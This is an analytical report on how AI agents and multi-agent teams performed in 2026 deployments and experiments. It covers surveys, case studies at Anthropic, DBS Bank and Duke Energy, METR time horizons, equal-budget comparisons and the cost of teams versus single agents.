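The research company Gartner forecast in June 2025 that organisations would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Blake says the expected reasons are unclear value and poor governance. Pan and colleagues cite the forecast among studies that "show agent deployments often fail or underdeliver", but a forecast isn't evidence of how deployments have performed, and nobody can check this one until the end of 2027.

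The forecast is also compatible with rapid growth. A company that starts ten projects and cancels four could still have six more agents in production than before. Pilots exist partly to identify projects that aren't worth continuing, so some cancellations mean the pilots are working.

The available surveys appear to conflict on how many AI agents reach production. Sellers (2026), in *AI Agent Statistics*, reports that 71% of respondents said fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports in *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* that 50% of agent projects are in production for limited uses or departments and another 23% are in mature use across the organisation. The surveys rely on people looking back or describing their current projects. To measure how many pilots last, researchers would need to follow a set of pilots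 from the start, including those that fail.

Both could be right. Suppose a department starts ten agents in a year, abandons six and puts four into production. A respondent asked what share of agents reach production would say 40%, while one asked about current projects would say all of them are in production, because the abandoned ones no longer count. Dynatrace's "limited uses" may also include projects that would be classed as pilots in other surveys.

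Sellers's 71% is a share of respondents, not of agents, but it does suggest that failure is common, which fits with the reliability problems Pan and colleagues heard about. The Executive Brief's *Enterprises aren’t failing models* reports that the 132 respondents to a May 2026 VentureBeat survey named cost and hallucination (false output from the model) as the leading technical obstacles when agents fail to reach production or to scale.

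### Where surveys and providers' figures clash

OpenAI's count of weekly Codex users tripled between March and June 2026, while the deployment rate in KPMG's survey stayed at about 54%. The two measures can diverge because OpenAI counts users and KPMG counts companies. A company that goes from ten employees using agents to 10,000 raises the first count but not the second. Many Codex users also have personal accounts, which company surveys miss. Much of the growth in 2026 probably came from heavier use by people and companies that already had agents.

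Pan and colleagues' ten-step limits are harder to reconcile with the hours-long runs in the providers' logs. Part of the difference is timing, since the interviews ended in November 2025, and part is that the long runs are exceptional. Claude Code averaged about ten actions per prompt, close to what Pan and colleagues found, although a step and an action may not be the same thing.

The providers' logs consist largely of coding, which is easy to test, so the agents in them probably have more freedom than organisations give agents in other kinds of work. When an AI agent handles insurance, for example, a mistake may surface only when a patient's approval is late.

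The survey results on value are also less encouraging than the providers' activity figures. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their company's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, even though large companies were scaling many more agents. The question covers all AI, not just agents, and any effect on profit may take more than a year to appear. However, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive.

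## How multi-agent systems work in production: case reports

The surveys give little detail about how agents in a team divide their work. The best descriptions come from companies that have built multi-agent systems. The fullest is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), and there are shorter accounts of a bank in Singapore and an American electricity company. At the bank and the electricity company, agents gather material, run calculations and write drafts, while people still make the decisions. These accounts are useful for learning how the systems work, but their claims about savings are less reliable because nearly all the numbers come from the companies that built or sold the systems.

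### Three ways to organise a team

In a fixed chain of specialised agents, developers set the order of work in advance. For example, a bank might use four agents to produce a report on whether to lend money to a furniture maker. The first extracts figures from the company's accounts, the second calculates how much debt the company can carry, the third compares the company with its competitors, and the fourth writes the report. Each agent passes its output to the next, usually as text or a completed form.

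A chain is easy to check because each step happens at a known point. Between steps, ordinary software can reject an incomplete form, and a person can approve the figures before the next agent uses them. Without such checks, if the first agent mistakes thousands for millions, the others will work correctly from a wrong number, and the report may read just as well as an accurate one. A chain is also poorly suited to unexpected findings. If the accounts mention a lawsuit, no agent will look into it unless the developers planned for lawsuits.

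An orchestrator with parallel subagents can respond to the lawsuit by starting a subagent to investigate it. The orchestrator gives the subagents instructions and checks the findings they return. It usually works from summaries, so it is more likely to notice that two subagents disagree than that one left something out. The design fails when the instructions are vague or the orchestrator's plan is wrong, since no other agent is responsible for correcting the plan.

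In the third design, agents exchange messages as equals. The agent reading the accounts might report that sales fell in March, and the one studying the market might reply that a competitor opened that month. The agents check each other's work, which helps most when they have different information. If they all run on the same model, they may make the same mistake. They can also repeat the same arguments or settle on a wrong answer, because none of them is responsible for ending the discussion. Frameworks such as AutoGen therefore have stopping conditions.

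Coordination among equals also becomes harder as the team grows. A team of *n* equals has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need to communicate, while an orchestrator needs only one link to each subagent. With six agents, that means 15 pairs among equals or five links with an orchestrator. With 20 agents, it means 190 pairs or 19 links.

None of the companies discussed here describes having agents work together as equals in production. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents in real time". Models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence of what they can do now.

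### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic built its system for questions that require a lot of searching, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The account describes the system in 2025, when it ran on Claude 4 models.

When a user asks a question, a lead agent, or orchestrator, makes a plan. It saves the plan outside its own history, because the system cuts the history once it passes 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search, assess what they find and search again, often using several tools at the same time.

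The lead agent combines the subagents' findings and decides whether to start more subagents. When it has enough information, it passes everything to a citation agent, which matches the report's claims to passages in the source documents. The user then receives the report.

The citation agent helps a reader trace a claim, but it doesn't establish that the source is right. Anthropic's human testers found that early versions of the system favoured content farms, which produce articles mainly to rank well in searches, over better sources such as academic papers, so the company added advice on source quality to the prompts. It also used a model to grade reports for accuracy, completeness and other qualities, but found that people still caught problems the automated tests missed.

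Many early failures came from poor delegation. Anthropic at first let the lead agent give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both researched supply chains in 2025. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic therefore wrote rough staffing rules into the prompt:

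| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No set number; each subagent has a clearly separate part |

Findings can also lose detail when they pass through the lead agent. Anthropic recommends that subagents save long results, such as code or reports, as files and send the lead agent only a reference. Another agent can then open the original instead of relying on a summary.

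In production, restarting a long job after a late tool failure would waste money and annoy the user, so Anthropic saved the system's state at regular checkpoints and resumed from where the error occurred. It also told the agent when a tool was failing so that the agent could try something else, which Anthropic said worked "surprisingly well".

Debugging was difficult because agents could take different steps each time they received the same request. Users complained that agents missed obvious information, and engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad search, a bad source or a broken tool. They solved this by tracing what agents did in production. They also monitored patterns in the agents' decisions, without reading individual conversations.

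Some agents were always halfway through a job, so a new prompt or tool could break their work. Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one.

In 2025, the lead agent still waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before doing anything else, so it couldn't redirect one that had gone off track, and the subagents couldn't share information with each other. One slow subagent could delay the whole batch. If each of five subagents independently had a 5% chance of stalling, at least one would stall about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Letting the lead agent continue while subagents were running would avoid this delay but make it harder to keep results consistent and stop errors from spreading.

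*Generator interconnection automation using multi-agent collaboration*, from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a different version of the orchestrator design. A developer defines the specialised agents beforehand, and a supervisor agent sends each request to the right one. Anthropic's lead agent instead creates subagents to suit the question. A preset team is easier to test and restrict, but it can't add a specialist for a problem nobody expected. The AWS sample code also passes the conversation so far to the specialists, which makes a vague instruction less damaging but gives each agent more text to read.

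People can also do the orchestrator's job themselves. When a Codex user runs three separate tasks at once, the user decides how to divide the work and what to do with the results.

### Credit memos at DBS Bank

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, uses agents to draft credit memos, the documents staff use to request approval for business loans. Staff used to prepare a memo by reading annual reports, analysing the customer's finances and studying its industry. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, agents now combine this material into a first draft. Bankers add their own knowledge of the client and can ask the agents for more research. The credit manager still makes the final decision, according to a May 2026 interview in The Business Times, *CEO Tan Su Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*.

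The number of agents is uncertain. The Business Times reports up to 70 agents. In August, finews.asia reported that the agents perform more than 70 tasks, which far fewer agents could do. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes "chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents", and is the only one of the three sources to call the system a chain.

It is also unclear how many of the 70 are agents in the strict sense. Some may choose their own searches, while others may be single prompts with one fixed job, such as summarising a page. A company that counts every prompt as an agent can truthfully report 70 steps and still mislead its audience about how the system works.

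If the system were a chain of 70 steps, each right 99% of the time, only 49% of memos would be free of errors. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, 93% would be. DBS's system probably does better than this, since many of the tasks don't depend on one another and many errors are harmless. The calculation still shows why a banker needs to review the draft, but a banker who rechecked all 70 parts would save little time.

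DBS tested the system with 150 employees before starting to extend it to about 1,500. Credit memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and the bank's target is to cut that time by at least 30%. A 30% cut would free up to 12% of the manager's time, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week.

DBS has a good way to check whether it meets the target. Chaban (2026), in *The trust*, an interview published by Google Cloud, reports that the bank often gives an AI tool to one group of staff and compares them with a group that doesn't have it. This is much better than comparing the same people before and after they get the tool, provided the two groups are similar. If the keenest bankers volunteered for the pilot, they might have been faster anyway. The interview reports that DBS's call-centre assistant cut the time spent on calls by up to 20%, but it gives no result for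 credit memos.

Companies can also limit what agents do without scripting every step. Lorica reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people, but doesn't script how its agents handle customers' problems. An engineer there warned that agents with overly rigid scripts can't handle situations developers didn't foresee.

### Grid planning at Duke Energy

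Before a new power plant connects to the grid, engineers must work out whether it would overload lines or make the grid unstable. Duke Energy, a large American electricity company, built a system with AWS to automate much of this work. Latitude Media's *Load growth is forcing lagging utilities to the cloud* describes agents that run simulations in parallel, check them against regulatory standards and bring in data from equipment inspections. Duke's engineers review the results and make the decisions, according to Lorica.

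Duke's system sounds more like an orchestrator than a strict chain because it runs simulations in parallel. AWS has published both kinds of design for this job. *From Generative to Agentic*, an AWS slide presentation (Wang, 2026), lists agents that check documents, build scenarios, run simulations, fix violations of the grid's limits and write the report. These agents follow the stages of a study in order, as they would in a chain.

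The AWS demonstration, which used mock data, has a supervisor instead. An agent first checks whether an application is complete and whether the proposed connection point is on the approved list. A person must then approve the application before it goes forward for study. Another agent starts the study, but a fixed sequence of ordinary programs builds a model of the grid, tests it for faults and instability, and divides the costs.

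In this design, established simulation software calculates how electricity flows, while the language model starts the calculations, looks up why a run failed and explains the results. This division of labour is sensible because the software is much easier to trust with the physics. If Duke's system works the same way, its agents do less of the engineering than Latitude Media's term "virtual engineers" implies. AWS lists four specialist agents in the demonstration, but its sample code connects three, because one of them does two of the jobs.

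Much of Duke Energy's reported time saving, from six weeks to 15 minutes, probably came from faster computing rather than AI. Joseph Santamaria, who leads AWS's energy business, cites the saving in EnergyTech's *Cloud in Front of the Meter* as an example of what AI can do for grid connections. But Amazon's *Duke Energy Collaborates with AWS to Develop Smart Grid Solutions* (2022) already gave 15 minutes as a target for moving simulations to the cloud, and did not mention agents. Latitude Media's sponsored article *Inside the Duke and AWS vision of grid planning in the cloud* (2024) reports that the simulations had gone from six weeks to hours by January 2024, with 15 minutes still expected in the future.

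The more recent Latitude Media article reports that the complete connection process, including preparing the study, has gone from months to hours since Duke introduced the agents. Simulation is only one part of that process, so the agents may have saved time in other parts. But the claim comes from AWS, which promotes Duke's project to other electricity companies as one to copy, and the article cites no independent audit.

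Many before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the effect of agents, because companies often improve their data and software before they introduce them. Lorica reports that Tottenham Hotspur, an English football club, spent about two years merging customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent to help fans. If fans now get answers faster, the better records are part of the reason, and they would have helped human staff too.

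### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known team is far bigger than any these companies describe. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The resulting proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If every agent ran for the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

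Ten thousand agents working as equals would form about 50 million pairs, so a team of this size almost certainly needs a hierarchy or a shared store of results. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how much credit the agents deserve. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

This was a single research run, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, an advantage that most businesses lack. Thousands of agents could therefore pursue bad ideas without harming the final result, as long as one line of work succeeded. No program can check a credit memo in the same way, because whether a borrower is a good risk depends partly on judgement and on events that haven't happened yet. A bank that used 10,000 agents would get more drafts but still need people to decide which one to trust.

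### What early adopters changed

Some companies that adopted agents early now use fewer of them or have stopped counting. Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at Kyndryl, Salesforce, Freeport-McMoRan and Adobe for the Fortune article *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*. The article covers agents in general and doesn't establish that the companies' agents work in teams.

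Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, said the count "wasn't telling me the true story" and began looking at whole business processes instead. Salesforce cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Andy White, who oversees Salesforce's use of its own products, said the company had "chased too much all at once". Neither executive knows how many of their company's workflows now use agents.

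DBS was at an earlier stage in May 2026. The Business Times reported that the bank's employees had created 10,000 personal agents within months, and that T-shirts at a leadership meeting read "Talk is cheap. Show me your agent." Making agents may help staff learn what the technology can do, but Kyndryl's experience suggests that the number created is a poor measure of how useful they are.

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the start. It looked for frequent, mostly manual work that relied on the kinds of data agents handle well, and is now introducing agents in about ten areas. The most successful use is preparing sales invoices, which are complicated because the price of each load depends on the by-products in it. In six months, agents processed invoices worth about $500 million for one product line. The company's chief information officer, Bert Odinet, reported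 significant cost savings, but Lazzaro gives no figure.

Adobe used agents to redesign a help desk for more than 30,000 employees, and it now measures more than how many requests the desk closes and how quickly. Toni Vanwinkle, who helps lead Adobe's work on AI, wants to know whether the time saved leads to something else, such as winning a client. This tests value better than counting agents or tasks, but it is harder to measure because a company can win a client for many reasons.

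These four companies are not typical. Fortune chose them from those that ranked highest for agent use in its own survey, and two of them, Adobe and Salesforce, sell agents. Companies whose projects failed completely have little reason to give interviews about them. Figures on failure are rarer, but Lorica reports that 88% of AI proofs of concept at the research company Wood Mackenzie never reached widespread deployment, and that the company has since built a shared platform for developing and running agents.

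Better models can also make a working system unnecessary. Around the end of 2023, DBS built its own reasoning steps around a language model to make its investment advice sheets more accurate, which it now regards as an early form of agents. Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, told Chaban that within nine months ordinary models could reason this way without the extra engineering, which made the bank's work redundant. Some of today's chains may become redundant too if they exist mainly to break a job into pieces small enough for a weaker model.

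## When several agents do better than one: controlled experiments

Controlled experiments compare teams of agents directly with a single agent. Case reports describe only the team, so they rarely show whether one agent could have done the job just as well. In the largest experiment, teams scored up to 81% higher than a single agent on financial research, up to 70% lower on step-by-step planning, and about the same on average. Teams help most when a task splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time. They also tend to use more tokens, so a higher score may not justify the extra cost.

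### What one agent can do

The best-known measure of a single agent's ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon (the human time at which the chance is one half), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

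By May 2026, the test was too easy to measure the best models accurately, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 17-fold in 15 months.

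The growth rate is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the new figure of 40 hours, that would mean a range of 17 to 92 hours.

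The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Unlike much office work, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and mostly have answers that a program can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's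 standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work. Some gap is expected because staff work depends on context that METR deliberately leaves out, but one this large is a good reason not to read "a work week" as a week of an employee's job.

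Of METR's choices, excluding work that splits easily matters most for the question of teams, because the time horizon then measures the kind of work in which a team helps least. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could share them out. A typical long task in its tests is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

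### Why long tasks fail

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but never recovers from an error completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It completes a 69-step task about 50% of the time and a 22-step task about 80% of the time. If an agent that followed this pattern could complete 50% of tasks that take 40 hours, it would complete 80% of tasks that take about 13 hours.

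Recovering from errors makes a large difference. If the agent notices and repairs half its errors, the 100-step task succeeds 61% of the time. A second agent could help catch errors by checking the work, but the first agent could also catch them by running a test.

The model assumes that every failure is random, but METR's data suggest that many are not. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More copies of the same agent would help with the mixed third, but would help little with the tasks it always fails unless the copies had different information, tools or instructions.

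### A team that won by spending more

When Anthropic built its research system in 2025, it compared a single agent with a team. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4, with subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. When asked about technology companies' board members, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one thing at a time and failed.

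Anthropic did not publish the scores behind that percentage. If the maximum score was 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%, since 53 × 1.9 is about 100. The team's advantage therefore came on a test where a single agent did fairly badly.

The team also used more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses roughly 3.75 times as many as one agent. Perhaps a single agent would have done as well with that many tokens. Anthropic's own analysis lends this idea some support. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the company concluded that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

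But one agent can't always make good use of more tokens, because its history fills up. Subagents have separate histories, so a team is partly a way to use more tokens effectively. The objection is strongest when the whole task would fit in one agent's history, because then separate histories don't give the team this advantage.

The figure of 3.75 is rough, because people probably give teams and single agents different tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. In that benchmark, single-agent runs averaged 121,000 tokens and team runs only about 63,000, because the single-agent tasks included the kind that used the most tokens. A fair comparison would give both the same tasks and the same budget.

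### Tests with equal budgets

The advantage of teams on reasoning questions mostly disappears when researchers give single agents the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested both on questions that require combining several facts, with equal numbers of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. Single agents consistently matched or beat the teams across several model families.

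The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Processing data can't add information about its source, so an agent's message can't contain more information about the problem than the agent had, and it usually contains less. A single agent avoids this loss by keeping everything in one history.

*PACE* (2026) lists several other comparisons from 2026 with similar results. Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate between agents often did no better than majority voting, in which the same model answers a question several times without discussion and the most common answer wins. Nguyen and colleagues found that majority voting matched or beat debate in 93% of settings. In another experiment, agents that had to reach a consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as one agent correcting its own work, and were no more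 accurate.

These results suggest that the gains came from the extra attempts and that conversation between the agents added little. They don't show that one attempt is enough, because majority voting also uses several runs. The results are mostly about debate, in which every agent has the same question and much the same knowledge, so they are weak evidence about an orchestrator that sends five subagents to read different documents.

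On some tasks, agents that discuss their work do better than a single agent even after accounting for the tokens they use. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divided each method's score by its token use. By this measure, a single agent did best at answering questions, while teams did best at writing stories and reducing stereotypes. To beat a single agent, a team had to increase its score by a larger factor than its token use. However, scores for stories are harder to trust than scores for questions with known answers.

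### The largest comparison

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams of agents on work that requires tools. They tested 260 configurations, covering nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five designs. One design was a single agent. In the other four, agents worked independently until a final step joined their answers, debated as equals, reported to an orchestrator, or both debated and reported to an orchestrator.

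Every design had the same prompts and tools and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But the paper's figures for success per token imply that teams with an orchestrator used about three times as many tokens in total as single agents, which would mean the comparison favored teams.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
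|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (equals) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (equals) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
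| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, but results varied so much between tasks that this average is little help in choosing a design.

The reasons for the two extremes are visible in the logs. In Finance Agent, a single agent searched the news, then opened company filings, and ran short of budget before it had gathered enough information. In a team, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered filings, and a third covered the effects on the business. They could work without waiting for one another, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

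In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the item. In the multi-agent team, one agent researched the recipe, one checked the inventory and one crafted. Looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the last agent was needed. The messages between agents used up tokens that they needed for planning.

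Kim and colleagues also argue that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse, because there is less room to improve but just as much coordination overhead. The results on SWE-bench Verified and PlanCraft fit this threshold, but those on Terminal-Bench and WorkBench don't. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored only 34.4%, yet adding an orchestrator still lowered the score. On WorkBench, a single agent scored 62.9%, and a team of equals did slightly better.

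The statistics behind the 45% threshold are weaker than the paper suggests. When the analysis accounted for having only six benchmarks, the term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents was no longer statistically significant. The term for the single agent's own score remained significant, but it shows mainly that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for a team too. It seems sensible to expect smaller gains from a team when one agent already does well, but 45% is not a reliable cut-off.

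The study's model is better at choosing a design than at predicting scores. It explained 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best of the five designs in 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data, so a company with a new kind of task would do better to run its own trial.

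Costs rose quickly as teams grew. By Kim and colleagues' fitted formula, going from five agents to ten triples the number of turns. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building apps used the fewest tokens per agent with around eight agents, but the total number of tokens, which the customer pays for, kept rising as agents were added.

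On BrowseComp-Plus, orchestrated teams did better with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator than the other way round. This conflicts with the common practice of giving the stronger model the lead role, as Anthropic did. Web search may depend more on the agents that do the reading, while a task that is hard to divide might need the stronger model as the orchestrator.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, and called the result "error amplification".

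| Design | Success rate, all benchmarks | Average turns | Error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | None possible |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for one agent, or about 1.2 times as often. The error amplification figure of 17.2 is therefore not a ratio of failure rates. Error amplification didn't help predict success once the analysis included the other measures of coordination.

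Independent teams did badly partly because of how Kim and colleagues built them. The final step pasted the agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so a wrong answer counted as much as a right one. A team that voted would probably have done better, since voting worked well in the reasoning experiments.

An orchestrator catches some errors because results pass through it before they reach the user. It cut the rate at which agents lost track of earlier information to 8.3%, from 15.8–25.2% for single agents. This is a little surprising, since an orchestrator that works from summaries can also lose details, but on these short tasks, having one agent responsible for the whole task seems to have mattered more. In the hybrid design, where subagents also wrote to each other, misunderstandings and conflicts over who did what became much more common.

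Checking by other agents can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in teams that had to estimate probabilities. One team discussed its answers too much, and the agents criticised each other until a correct minority view disappeared. Another team, a chain of agents, discussed too little. It ended with a confident estimate because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

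### What goes wrong in teams

The most widely used list of team failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts failures from 1,642 logs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types and three groups:

- System design: the instructions or roles were wrong or unclear, or an agent did not follow them.
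- Misalignment between agents: an agent drifted off the task, withheld information or ignored what another agent had told it.
- Verification: the team stopped too early, or checked its result badly or not at all.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same list and gives rates for individual types of failure. Disobeying the task's instructions accounts for 11.8%, approving a wrong result for 9.1%, drifting off the task for 7.4%, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, and withholding information for 0.8%. Verification failures also strongly predicted that the whole task would fail.

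Single agents can also disobey instructions, drift or stop early. Because the logs all come from teams, the list shows how teams fail but not how many of those failures were caused by working as a team. Kim and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of the cause because it includes single agents on the same tasks.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if the organisation is badly designed (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). But *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version of their study tried clearer roles and different ways of organising the agents, and that these changes did not solve the problem.

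The evidence from 2026 supports part of this view. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with the other two models it tested, so a better model does prevent some failures. But equal-budget tests still find little benefit from debate, so the overhead of coordination remains.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the best models of late 2026. The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' experiment were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 17 times GPT-5's. A single current agent could probably do much of the Finance Agent test without help, which would shrink the largest gain in the table. Newer models may also be better at delegating, and people now give them tasks far longer than any in these six benchmarks. OpenAI's run of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that a huge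 team can succeed, but it included no comparison with a single agent on the same budget.

### When a team is worth its price

Suppose a job has four parts, and an agent gets each part right 95% of the time. All four parts come out right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), whether one agent does them all or four agents do one each. Dividing the work saves time but doesn't by itself prevent errors.

If another agent checks each part and catches and repairs half the failures, each part succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole job succeeds 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% of the time. This assumes the checker never damages good work. If it spoils 1% of the good parts, the job succeeds 87% of the time, and if it spoils more than about 2.6%, the team would do better without it.

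The checker and the coordination cost money. Say the single agent uses $1 of tokens per job and the team uses 3.75 times as much, as in Anthropic's averages. The team costs $2.75 more and succeeds 8.9 percentage points more often, so each additional success costs $2.75 / 0.089 ≈ $31. More generally, if one agent costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a team costs *C* and succeeds with probability *q*, the team is worth its price when

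*V* > (*C* − *c*) / (*q* − *p*),

where *V* is the difference in value between a success and a failure, including any damage the failure does. A team that drafts routine emails would not clear $31. A team that checks the figures in a loan application easily would.

Retrying a single agent may be cheaper than using a team. If a program can check the result and failures are random, running the agent a second time whenever it fails raises the success rate to nearly 97% at an average cost of about $1.19, which beats the team on both success and cost. Code can often be checked this way, which is another reason the poor results of teams on SWE-bench Verified are unsurprising. Retrying doesn't help when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, or when the agent makes the same mistake every time.

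In Anthropic's comparison, the team of agents scored 1.9 times as high as the single agent and used perhaps 3.75 times as many tokens, or about twice as many per point. The difference in dollars was probably smaller, because the subagents ran on a cheaper model. A user who needs the answer might gladly pay double, especially since running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

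### Why falling prices favour teams

Tokens are getting much cheaper for a given level of ability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

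As tokens get cheaper, the difference in dollars between a team and one agent shrinks, though the team in the example still costs 3.75 times as much. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the extra $2.75 becomes 21 cents after one year, and an additional success costs $2.40 instead of $31. Many jobs are worth more than $2.40 and less than $31 to get right, so for these a team becomes worth its cost within a year. After about six months, the team would cost what the single agent costs today.

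Other measures of price have fallen much less. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared 21,024 listed prices and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices dropped.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost of one additional success now | After one year | After two years |
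|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $31 | $2.40 | $0.18 |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached) | $31 | $6.60 | $1.40 |
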